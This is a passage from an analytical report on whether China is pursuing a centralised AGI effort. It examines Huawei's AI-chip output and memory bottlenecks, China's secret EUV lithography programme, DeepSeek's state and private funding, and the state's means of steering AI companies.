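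It is harder to rule out that Beijing wants AGI but expects it later. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, quoted by NDTV Profit, thinks Beijing's main aim is to end its dependence on the United States in two or three years. If China's leaders expected the decisive stage of AI development in the 2030s, they could sensibly spend the 2020s on the chip industry, and outsiders would see the same policy they see now. The procurement record is therefore much stronger evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon than that it doesn't want AGI.

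Even against a short timeline, the evidence is not overwhelming, because refusing the chips may have set China back only slightly. Adding 600,000 H200s to 1.8 million H100-equivalents would increase the stock by a third. At the earlier rate of just over three months per doubling, that is worth little more than one month of progress if the chips are distributed in proportion to existing stocks. Officials who wanted to win a race might accept a month's delay in return for independence.

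If a single developer with 150,000 H100-equivalents received the entire Hong Kong stock, it would have five times as much compute, a gain of about seven and a half months. The stock would also be large enough for a whole frontier project, estimated earlier at 330,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Using these chips would not have displaced any existing users in China. American licences were an obstacle, since each covered a named buyer and a limited number of chips, but a government set on centralising compute would have had a strong incentive to bring the chips in first and deal with Washington's objections afterwards. The Chinese government left them in Hong Kong, probably because it had no project to centralise compute or did not think the project urgent enough to justify depending on Nvidia.

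It is also possible that nobody in Beijing weighed AGI against self-reliance. MIIT is responsible for the chip industry, the CAC for security and the commerce ministry for trade disputes, and each had its own reasons to limit imports. The result could be a policy that no one designed as a whole. That would still be evidence against a concerted national effort, which would need someone with the power to overrule all three.

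Washington's November rule makes the chips in Hong Kong more valuable to China, because companies that lose access to rented compute abroad have to replace it. Beijing does not appear to have released the chips by early December. If it releases them in 2027, the number of buyers will matter more than the number of chips.

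## How many AI chips China can make

A Chinese AGI project that couldn't rely on Nvidia chips would need chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of accelerators, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but on paper it is enough for about two projects to each repeat the Grok 4 training run. The tightest limit on production is memory. Beijing is using a party commission, state money and secret laboratories to remove this and other limits, so the whole-nation system is easiest to see in chipmaking.

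### From design to finished chip

Huawei's Ascend series leads among Chinese AI accelerators, and Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design their own. These companies compete for the same factories and memory, so another good design adds little to the number of chips China can make. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that foundry capacity, yields and scarce memory could limit its output.

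A foundry prints chip designs onto silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. US rules stop Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that Nvidia uses, so SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes most of theirs. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and makes defects more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

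Workers then cut the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and discard those that don't work. The share that works is the yield. Defects fall more or less at random, so large dies are much more likely to catch one:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% working dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres. The same formula gives about 35% at 400 square millimetres. Huawei seems to have designed its chips around this drop in yield. Its 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 each and a lower rated speed for 16-bit calculations.

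Packaging joins the logic dies to their memory on a very densely wired base. China has experienced packaging companies, but a fault at this stage can ruin both good dies and good memory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the hardest part to obtain. It consists of ordinary memory dies stacked together, which lets the processor read data much faster. Since December 2024 the United States has barred the three big producers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, from selling it to China. As of late November 2026 no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, has sent samples of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, to several chip designers. But only 20% to 30% of the HBM it makes works, against about 70% at SK hynix.

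### Calculating a year's output

The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose Huawei gets 10,000 wafers a month from SMIC in 2026 and uses them all for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory. Each wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and each chip needs two dies and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose also that 80% of packaged chips work, the rate Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, and that Huawei has 1.2 million Chinese-made HBM stacks. The stack figure is calculated from Epoch's estimate of how many of these chips Chinese memory could support in 2026.

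- dies printed = 12 × 10,000 × 140 = 16.8 million
- working dies = 35% of 16.8 million ≈ 5.9 million
- chips that the dies allow = 5.9 million ÷ 2 ≈ 2.9 million
- chips that the memory allows = 1.2 million ÷ 4 = 300,000
- finished chips = 80% of 300,000 = 240,000

Huawei would have ten times as much logic as it had memory for, so it could double its chip output by doubling its memory supply, without making any more logic wafers.

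It is unclear how many wafers Huawei can get. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and forecast that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. Some of those wafers are needed for phone processors. On the assumptions above, if SMIC made every die, all the Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month. This is less than a fifth of the higher capacity figure but more than half of the lower one, so wafers could become scarce soon after the memory problem eased.

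Huawei can exceed the 240,000 in the example because it has other memory. Epoch's estimate for 2026 has four parts:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the US ban | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
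| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic if CXMT had still not reached volume production in November. However, Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's card based on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM from a supplier that Huawei does not name, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. If Tom's Hardware is right, Huawei has an unidentified source of HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, and memory limits its chip production less than Epoch thinks.

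### Competing estimates

Published figures for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The conversions below count a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5. The conversion is an upper limit for any 2025 total that includes the older, weaker 910B.

| Estimate | 2025 chips | H100-equivalents | 2026 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all of China | 200,000 | 160,000 | – | – |
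| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 320,000 | 1 million | 650,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 640,000 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | 560,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 640,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 640,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The Commerce Department, which gave its figure in June 2025, runs the export controls and so had an interest in a low number. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire starts from reports that Huawei planned to make 300,000 to 400,000 chips. He then assumes growth, and doubles every figure for his high case. He describes 800,000 as twice the highest public estimate, but the Japanese bank Mizuho had expected about 700,000, according to South China Morning Post's *How Huawei’s silicon strategy defies US sanctions to advance China’s AI ambitions*.

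The 805,000 figure attributed to SemiAnalysis comes from The Decoder. McGuire says the same firm forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of the memory shortage. It is unclear why the two accounts differ. Epoch AI adds up the memory available from each source and calculates how many chips it could support.

The higher figures for 2025 now look more likely. In September 2026 Huawei announced that customers had installed over 1,000 large systems built from the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. At 384 chips each, these systems would contain more than 384,000 chips. This doesn't confirm the higher figures, because the system count is Huawei's own, some systems may be smaller, and some of the chips date from 2026.

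For 2026 the range is narrower. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a 2025 Bloomberg report, gives Huawei's plan as 600,000 910Cs and at most 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's total. But Epoch's estimate agrees with a later Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Epoch also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip production by compute, so other makers would raise the national total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This fits reasonably well with official figures, which show China's AI compute growing by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, though some of that came from imported chips.

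Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range of estimates, Huawei's chips provide only 6% as much compute as Nvidia's. The United States also has other suppliers, such as Google.

China's chip supply looks better when compared with the needs of a whole frontier project, an estimated 330,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. But half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which it designed for the first stage of answering a user's request. Their slow memory makes them a poor choice for training. The 910Cs and 950DTs together come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, so one project could use nearly all of the year's better training chips. Beijing could take those and leave the 950PRs to run the country's chatbots. Centralisation would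 then hurt ordinary users less than the national totals suggest, though it would badly hurt companies that also train models.

### What happens when the foreign parts run out

Much of Huawei's output so far has relied on foreign dies and memory, so it isn't a guide to what China can make alone. SemiAnalysis counted 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei, which bought them through another company, Sophgo, despite the export controls. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months before the HBM ban. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

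With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggled HBM would add to this. Epoch expects China to have much more memory by then, but Nvidia's chips will do far more calculation per gigabyte. Huawei's output will therefore be limited less by the shortage of HBM and more by the weakness of its chips.

In an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, several times all the compute China has today, according to what Epoch AI calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The scenario assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Analysts forecast lower memory capacity, with some at 1.4 million wafers a month. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but a government that wanted one very large project, rather than parity with the United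 States, could build it much more easily in 2030 than in 2026.

China's official target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 depends on this growth. It is equivalent to about 9.9 million H100s, so China has to add the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s a year from late 2026. Huawei can't supply that until its memory shortage eases, and the other chipmakers want the same memory.

### Joining many weak chips

Huawei compensates for its slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips across 16 racks. It uses optical connections between racks because copper cables don't carry such fast signals far enough.

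Huawei can't keep full-speed links between all the chips in the much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Sixty-four chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods make up the full system of 8,192. Each chip can send a terabyte of data per second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Engineers therefore have to divide a model so that most data moves between chips in the same rack. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast data moves across the whole system. With 8-bit training, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 21 SuperPoDs for 100 days.

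Large systems work particularly well for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are tiny. Epoch thinks Huawei could narrow the gap with Nvidia on these models, but finds too little evidence from real use to assume that it has.

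The extra hardware increases electricity use. By the figures given earlier, the CloudMatrix draws 560 kilowatts for the speed of about 300 H100s, or 1.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, not counting the network between servers. So Huawei uses roughly 40% more power for the same speed than an Nvidia design from 2022, and the gap with Nvidia's current chips is much wider. At the CloudMatrix's rate, all of Huawei's 2026 output would draw about 1.6 gigawatts before cooling.

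China can afford the extra electricity. Each H100-equivalent needs roughly half a kilowatt more, which costs about $290 a year at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while the chips themselves cost around $40,000 at the price Epoch assumes for the 950DT. A total of 1.6 gigawatts is also small compared with the 28 gigawatts that China's data centres already had at the end of 2025. Reliability may be a more serious problem, because a system with thousands of optical parts has many more components that can fail during a training run.

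McGuire objects that Huawei can't build enough of these systems. Even in his high case, its chips through 2027 would fill about 600 SuperPoDs, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks. This is a strong argument that China can't match American compute, but a weak one that it can't equip a single project, which would need about 80 to 120 SuperPoDs.

### Funds and state companies

The state was investing in chipmaking long before it worried about AGI, and its first national chip fund dates from 2014. The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors set up the third in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. This third fund builds capacity by buying stakes in companies along the whole production chain, but its managers do not decide who gets the finished AI chips.

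The fund is no longer the only large source of money. CXMT alone made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, as the world price of memory soared. It is using the money to build factories in Shanghai and Hefei, and plans to put HBM lines at the Shanghai site. With these profits, CXMT needs less help from Beijing than it did two years ago, and probably has more freedom to choose what to make.

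Direct state control is clearer in lithography equipment. Shanghai Aishengna, a company with two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan of registered capital, has begun mass production of immersion DUV machines, which project light through a layer of water to print smaller patterns. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker, and from the older Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. About five machines are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. They still need testing and lag well behind ASML's. For now, they are mainly useful as a backup in case Western governments block sales or repairs of the foreign machines that SMIC and CXMT depend on.

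China has apparently brought rival lithography teams together under one state company, which is what a centralised AGI project would do with AI researchers.

### The secret lithography programme

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Skye Jacobs's summary of the investigation, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers on the team copied parts of the Dutch company's design, and the team used components from old machines, some bought at auction. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), these engineers worked under false names, as Wang Ganchang had in China's nuclear weapons programme.

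The effort is also organised similarly to the bomb programme. It belongs to a semiconductor strategy run by Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. StratNews Global, drawing on Reuters, reports that Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country, involving thousands of engineers. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, describes two groups developing light sources in parallel, one under a former ASML engineer. The Changchun Institute of Optics works on the mirrors. Jacobs reports that China's mirrors are still less precise than those made by Zeiss, ASML's German supplier.

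The official goal was to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. No such chip appears to have been announced by early December 2026. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China is developing EUV equipment but gave no date. His statement is further evidence that a programme exists, but doesn't show how far it has progressed.

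Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by Tsinghua University alumni, exhibited a prototype light source around the same time. It claims an output of over 15 watts and expects to bring the technology to market in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with 125 to 150 watts in an early series of ASML production machines, which was still too little for high-volume manufacturing. Langdao also seems to measure its light at the source, before the mirrors absorb some of it, and did not switch the device on at the exhibition. It is unclear whether the company has any part in the Shenzhen project.

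Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but is unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and Samsung recently ordered about 20 machines for a single plant, so China would need a whole industry of suppliers as well as a working prototype. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, gives a further reason for caution in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). He says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and publicity brings in funds. That concern applies more to Langdao's exhibit than to a laboratory that Beijing has tried to hide. But specialists have underestimated the programme before, as ASML's chief executive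 had expected China to need many years even to reach the prototype stage.

### Whether chipmaking is part of an AGI project

The EUV programme has a party commission, a lead organisation, secrecy and researchers drawn from many institutions. A programme with those features would fairly count as a national AGI project if it were training a frontier model. But EUV machines make chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as for AI. The people who compared the programme to the Manhattan Project when speaking to Reuters were talking about semiconductors, though Semafor's headline calls it an AI "Manhattan Project".

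The initiative's timing also suggests an aim broader than AGI. Reuters' sources described a six-year effort, which would have begun in about 2019, well before ChatGPT. At that time, the United States was cutting Huawei off from American technology and pressing the Netherlands not to sell EUV machines to China. These measures gave Beijing good reason to want its own chip industry, whatever it thought about AGI.

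A leadership that expected AGI in 2028 would gain almost nothing from a machine that might make its first chips in 2030. The machine would be much more useful to one that expected AGI in the mid-2030s. But a desire for self-reliance alone would explain the machine equally well, as it would the limits on Nvidia chips. The programme does show that Beijing can organise a concentrated, secret technical effort.

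The industry's use of its present capacity is more informative. In 2026 CXMT used only about 9% of its memory wafers for HBM, by Epoch's estimate, while it earned record profits from memory for phones, computers and servers. A government in a hurry to train frontier models could have ordered it to convert more lines. Low yields partly justify not doing so, since most of the extra HBM would have been scrapped, but even at a poor yield, many more wafers would have given Huawei more memory.

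Huawei's most advanced technique is also going into phones first. LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, appeared in the Mate 90 phone processor in October 2026, while the first Ascend AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Phone chips are the sensible place to learn the technique, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that Huawei is putting phones ahead of AI. Two phone dies at 70% yield make a working stack about half the time, before counting bonding faults, but two dies of 800 square millimetres do so only about 1% of the time. Phone chips also produce much less heat.

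Huawei sells its AI chips to competing companies. Its 2026 orders came from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and demand has pushed up the price of the 950PR chip by about 20%, Tom's Hardware reports. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports a 60% rise for the 950DT. Such increases suggest that customers are bidding against each other for scarce chips. They would have less chance to do so if officials had reserved most of the supply.

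DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and with 8-bit training they could finish the Grok 4 run in a little over 100 days. Huawei's engineers also worked closely with DeepSeek before it released its V4 model. DeepSeek's order could be an ordinary purchase by a company that needs chips, and delivery may take well into 2027. DeepSeek also still uses Nvidia chips for training. But if it received the full order while Alibaba and ByteDance waited, it would have the kind of priority that a state-backed lead developer would need.

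## How far the state directs the AI companies

DeepSeek's large order for Huawei chips makes it the most plausible candidate for a state-backed lead developer, and state institutions became major investors in the company in autumn 2026. But its founder still controls it, most of the new money is private, and its rivals are still raising money and buying chips. The state can influence all of these companies in many ways. In the best-documented cases, it has done so to control information, keep technology in China and help Chinese chipmakers, not to take compute from one developer and give it to another.

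### What the companies want and where they get compute

Company leaders talk about AGI far more freely than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gives a commercial reason for making AGI his company's ultimate goal. He argues that AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry, because wages account for about half of the world's GDP. Robin Li of Baidu was less enthusiastic and said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI.

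Most of these companies have a fairly practical idea of AGI. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 for Asia Society, found that Chinese developers define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company with that goal can follow the government's AI Plus policy with little conflict, since both aim at AI that does useful work.

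| Developer | Stated aim | Main sources of compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI before short-term profit | Nvidia and Huawei chips, and a large site planned in Inner Mongolia |
| Alibaba | AGI as its "ultimate goal" | Its own cloud, with 380 billion yuan of investment over three years announced in 2025 |
| ByteDance | Long-term AGI research in a team called Seed Edge | Its own data centres and chips rented abroad |
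| Tencent | Mainly AI for its own products | Its own data centres and chips rented abroad |
| Zhipu | AGI built on large models | Rented capacity, some of it with Huawei chips, and a site planned in northern China |
| Moonshot | AGI | Allegedly Nvidia Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia |

Graylin reports that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class hardware, accessed through partners abroad. Paul Triolo, writing in the same Asia Society collection, expects Moonshot to keep its main training runs on Nvidia chips if it can get thousands of them. He thinks the first users of Huawei's new SuperPoDs will be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom companies and laboratories that need all-Chinese equipment. The leading start-ups therefore prefer to train their best models on compute that Beijing can direct less easily.

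Washington's November rule on rented chips could push developers back to data centres in China, where officials have much more say over who gets good chips.

Serving customers also limits how much compute the companies can use for research. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers a January AGI summit where researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. Bloomberg reported at the time that Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said meeting customers' demands took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to its next generation of models. If Alibaba had been part of a state AGI programme, it could have turned some of those customers away.

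### DeepSeek's new investors

Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek for years. The company began accepting outside investment in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). The first round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself and about 10 billion from Tencent.

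Most investors in DeepSeek had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and may not sell for five years. *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that China's state-backed AI fund was an exception, because it invested directly and kept its voting rights. The fund contributed only about 980 million yuan (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). That is less than 0.3% of the company at the 351 billion yuan valuation that Reuters derives from an investor's filing. The state cannot outvote Liang with so small a stake, but the investment may give it a better view of DeepSeek's plans.

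DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. State investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% of the first round, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Registration records confirm that both telecom companies invested (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). The memory maker CXMT and the chip foundry SMIC also invested.

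DeepSeek therefore has ties to the state carriers, which would run most of the data centres in the plan Bloomberg reported, and to the companies that make some of the scarcest parts of Chinese AI chips. These shareholders would be useful if Beijing wanted to favour one developer quietly, but they may simply want a stake in a successful company that is also a customer. Together, the second-round investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, again without votes. If the state investors' part of that stake is proportional to the money they put in, they own about 4.7% of the company.

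DeepSeek could now build a very large cluster with mostly private money, so such a cluster would no longer be strong evidence of a state project. The two rounds together raised about $23 billion. That would pay for about 340,000 H100-equivalents at the cost of the VNET site in Ulanqab, which was about $68,000 per H100-equivalent. This is near the bottom of the range estimated earlier for a whole frontier project. The state investors' money would cover about 65,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek won't spend everything on data centres, because it also has salaries and other costs.

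杨 adds that DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round partway through because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble. A company that expected the state to supply its chips would have worried less about either. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai and has hired the state-owned broker CITIC Securities. Listed companies have to publish accounts, so a sudden change in who paid for DeepSeek's compute would be hard to hide, although listed companies can still do secret work, as defence manufacturers do.

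Graylin nonetheless thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends on its standing as a national champion and on investors' expectation of long-term state support. That expectation may matter more than the shareholding, because it lets DeepSeek spend heavily on research without showing a profit. The aim of that research is Liang's own, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI.

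Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department. The company will probably recruit some researchers from rivals, which outsiders could mistake for the start of a merger. The rivals also have money to keep their staff. Tencent, one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, develops competing models.

### What company leaders say about self-improving AI

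In 2026 several Chinese developers began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, called it a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

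The most detailed Chinese plan is a paper of 17 September by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the five stages. At first an AI only carries out improvements engineers designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself. In later stages it decides what new information or experience it needs, and keeps adapting after its release. In the last stage it improves its own methods for improving AI. A chatbot correcting one of its own answers does not count as self-improvement, because later systems have to inherit the improvement.

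The paper gives no dates but predicts faster progress in software, where a program can test its own work, than in robotics or scientific discovery. A private company, a university and a state-backed laboratory all contributed to it, which is evidence that researchers collaborate across these institutions. It is weak evidence of a single programme, because the contributors published it where their competitors could read it.

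Zhipu said in September that about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or up to $3 billion, would go to its next model and a "fully self-training system". Zhipu has an incentive to impress shareholders, so it may be overstating what the system can do. MiniMax, another start-up, says its 2.7 model could update its memory and build new skills while running training experiments.

Self-improvement could strengthen or weaken the case for pooling compute. If AI systems did most of the research, a developer with more chips could run more of them and make faster progress. A government that believed this would have good reason to concentrate chips. But the September paper predicts that self-improvement will reduce the labour and computing costs of building a model, which would make a small developer more competitive. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told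 the South China Morning Post that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware but that the shortage still hurts them.

### The state's means of influence

The state invests in several competing AI companies. In January 2025 Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI companies over five years, though ChinaTalk notes that the programme also covers robotics, biological manufacturing and new materials. Zhipu received money from several state funds that March. Graylin found that central and local governments often ask start-ups for shares, but that companies that plan to expand abroad try to refuse because foreign customers distrust state ownership. If founders can refuse, the state controls them less tightly than the law would allow.

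Special shares can give the state influence out of proportion to their size. In 2021 a state-backed company, part-owned by a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both businesses distribute news or video, so the most likely motive is control over content. A state-appointed director might learn about a company's data centre plans, but knowing those plans would not let the state decide who uses the chips.

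Local governments offer start-ups office space, some compute and meetings with city and provincial leaders. Companies told Graylin that the meetings were often the most valuable part. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have also announced AI initiatives that pool compute and data for research on large models. These schemes move some compute towards favoured users, but the amounts are small and each province favours its own companies.

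Pressure to use Huawei chips mostly affects a developer's choice of hardware. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) reports that officials steered DeepSeek towards Huawei hardware, and that the two companies have since worked together on programming tools for Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. This pressure can leave developers with less useful compute, because engineers spend time adapting their programs to slower hardware. A government trying to give one company the best possible chance of reaching AGI would probably exempt that company from the pressure.

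Triolo expects the government to work with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to divide up SMIC's new advanced capacity, which would come closer to allocating compute. If Huawei gets wafers that Alibaba's chip unit wanted, Alibaba will have fewer chips of its own design but can still buy Huawei's. The effect on AI developers therefore depends on which customers Huawei supplies first.

Officials have restricted travel by some people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. Soon after, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A secret AGI project would need such limits, but a government worried about losing valuable staff and technology would impose them too.

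Developers also need the CAC's permission to offer chatbots to the public. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for the regulator to finish its rules before releasing it to the general public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as a sign that Beijing will accept slower progress to keep control. The licensing requirement applies to public release and puts little restriction on the models companies train in private.

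Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials had met large technology companies about limiting overseas access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Yet the heads of AI laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models. He suggests that the laboratories had not yet heard about the planned limits, that officials disagreed, or that the limits were narrower than reported.

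Beijing has also blocked a foreign takeover. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent developer whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January, and the NDRC blocked the deal in the spring. By July Tencent was reportedly buying Manus for more than Meta had offered, according to Asia Society. The case shows that Beijing can stop an American company from acquiring a team and its technology even after the team's company has left China. If the report was right, Manus was going to one of DeepSeek's private rivals rather than to a state programme.

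In an emergency the state could take the AI companies' equipment. The National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, lets it requisition civilian property once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilisation. The Emergency Response Law gives local governments similar powers during disasters and epidemics. In February 2020 officials in Dali, in the south-west, used emergency powers to seize face masks on their way to Chongqing. Higher authorities had the masks returned and punished the officials. Chinese officials can therefore redirect scarce goods within days, but other parts of the state may object. An AGI project would fit neither law well, so Beijing would more likely give the companies private instructions.

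Officials did not take a working cluster from one AI developer and assign it to another in any of these cases. Local subsidies, import licences for Nvidia chips and the division of SMIC's capacity can all influence who gets new compute. So far there are many known beneficiaries, and many of them compete with one another.

### The state-backed laboratories

The state has laboratories of its own that could run an AGI project, but the clusters they have disclosed are small by frontier standards. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which Gao Wen directs, built a system called Cloud Brain II with 4,096 of Huawei's original Ascend 910 chips. Its peak speed is about 1 EFLOPS. A planned successor would reach 16 EFLOPS, or roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% of that speed, the Grok 4 training run would take almost three years:

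5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 1.6 × 10^19) ≈ 8.9 × 10^7 seconds

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, was once ahead of China's companies. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led that work, went on to build Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who took part in it, went on to build Moonshot. The academy has thus helped to supply private companies with their leaders, whereas in *AI 2027* the government draws researchers out of companies and into one project. The academy now concentrates more on open software that helps developers use different makes of Chinese chip.

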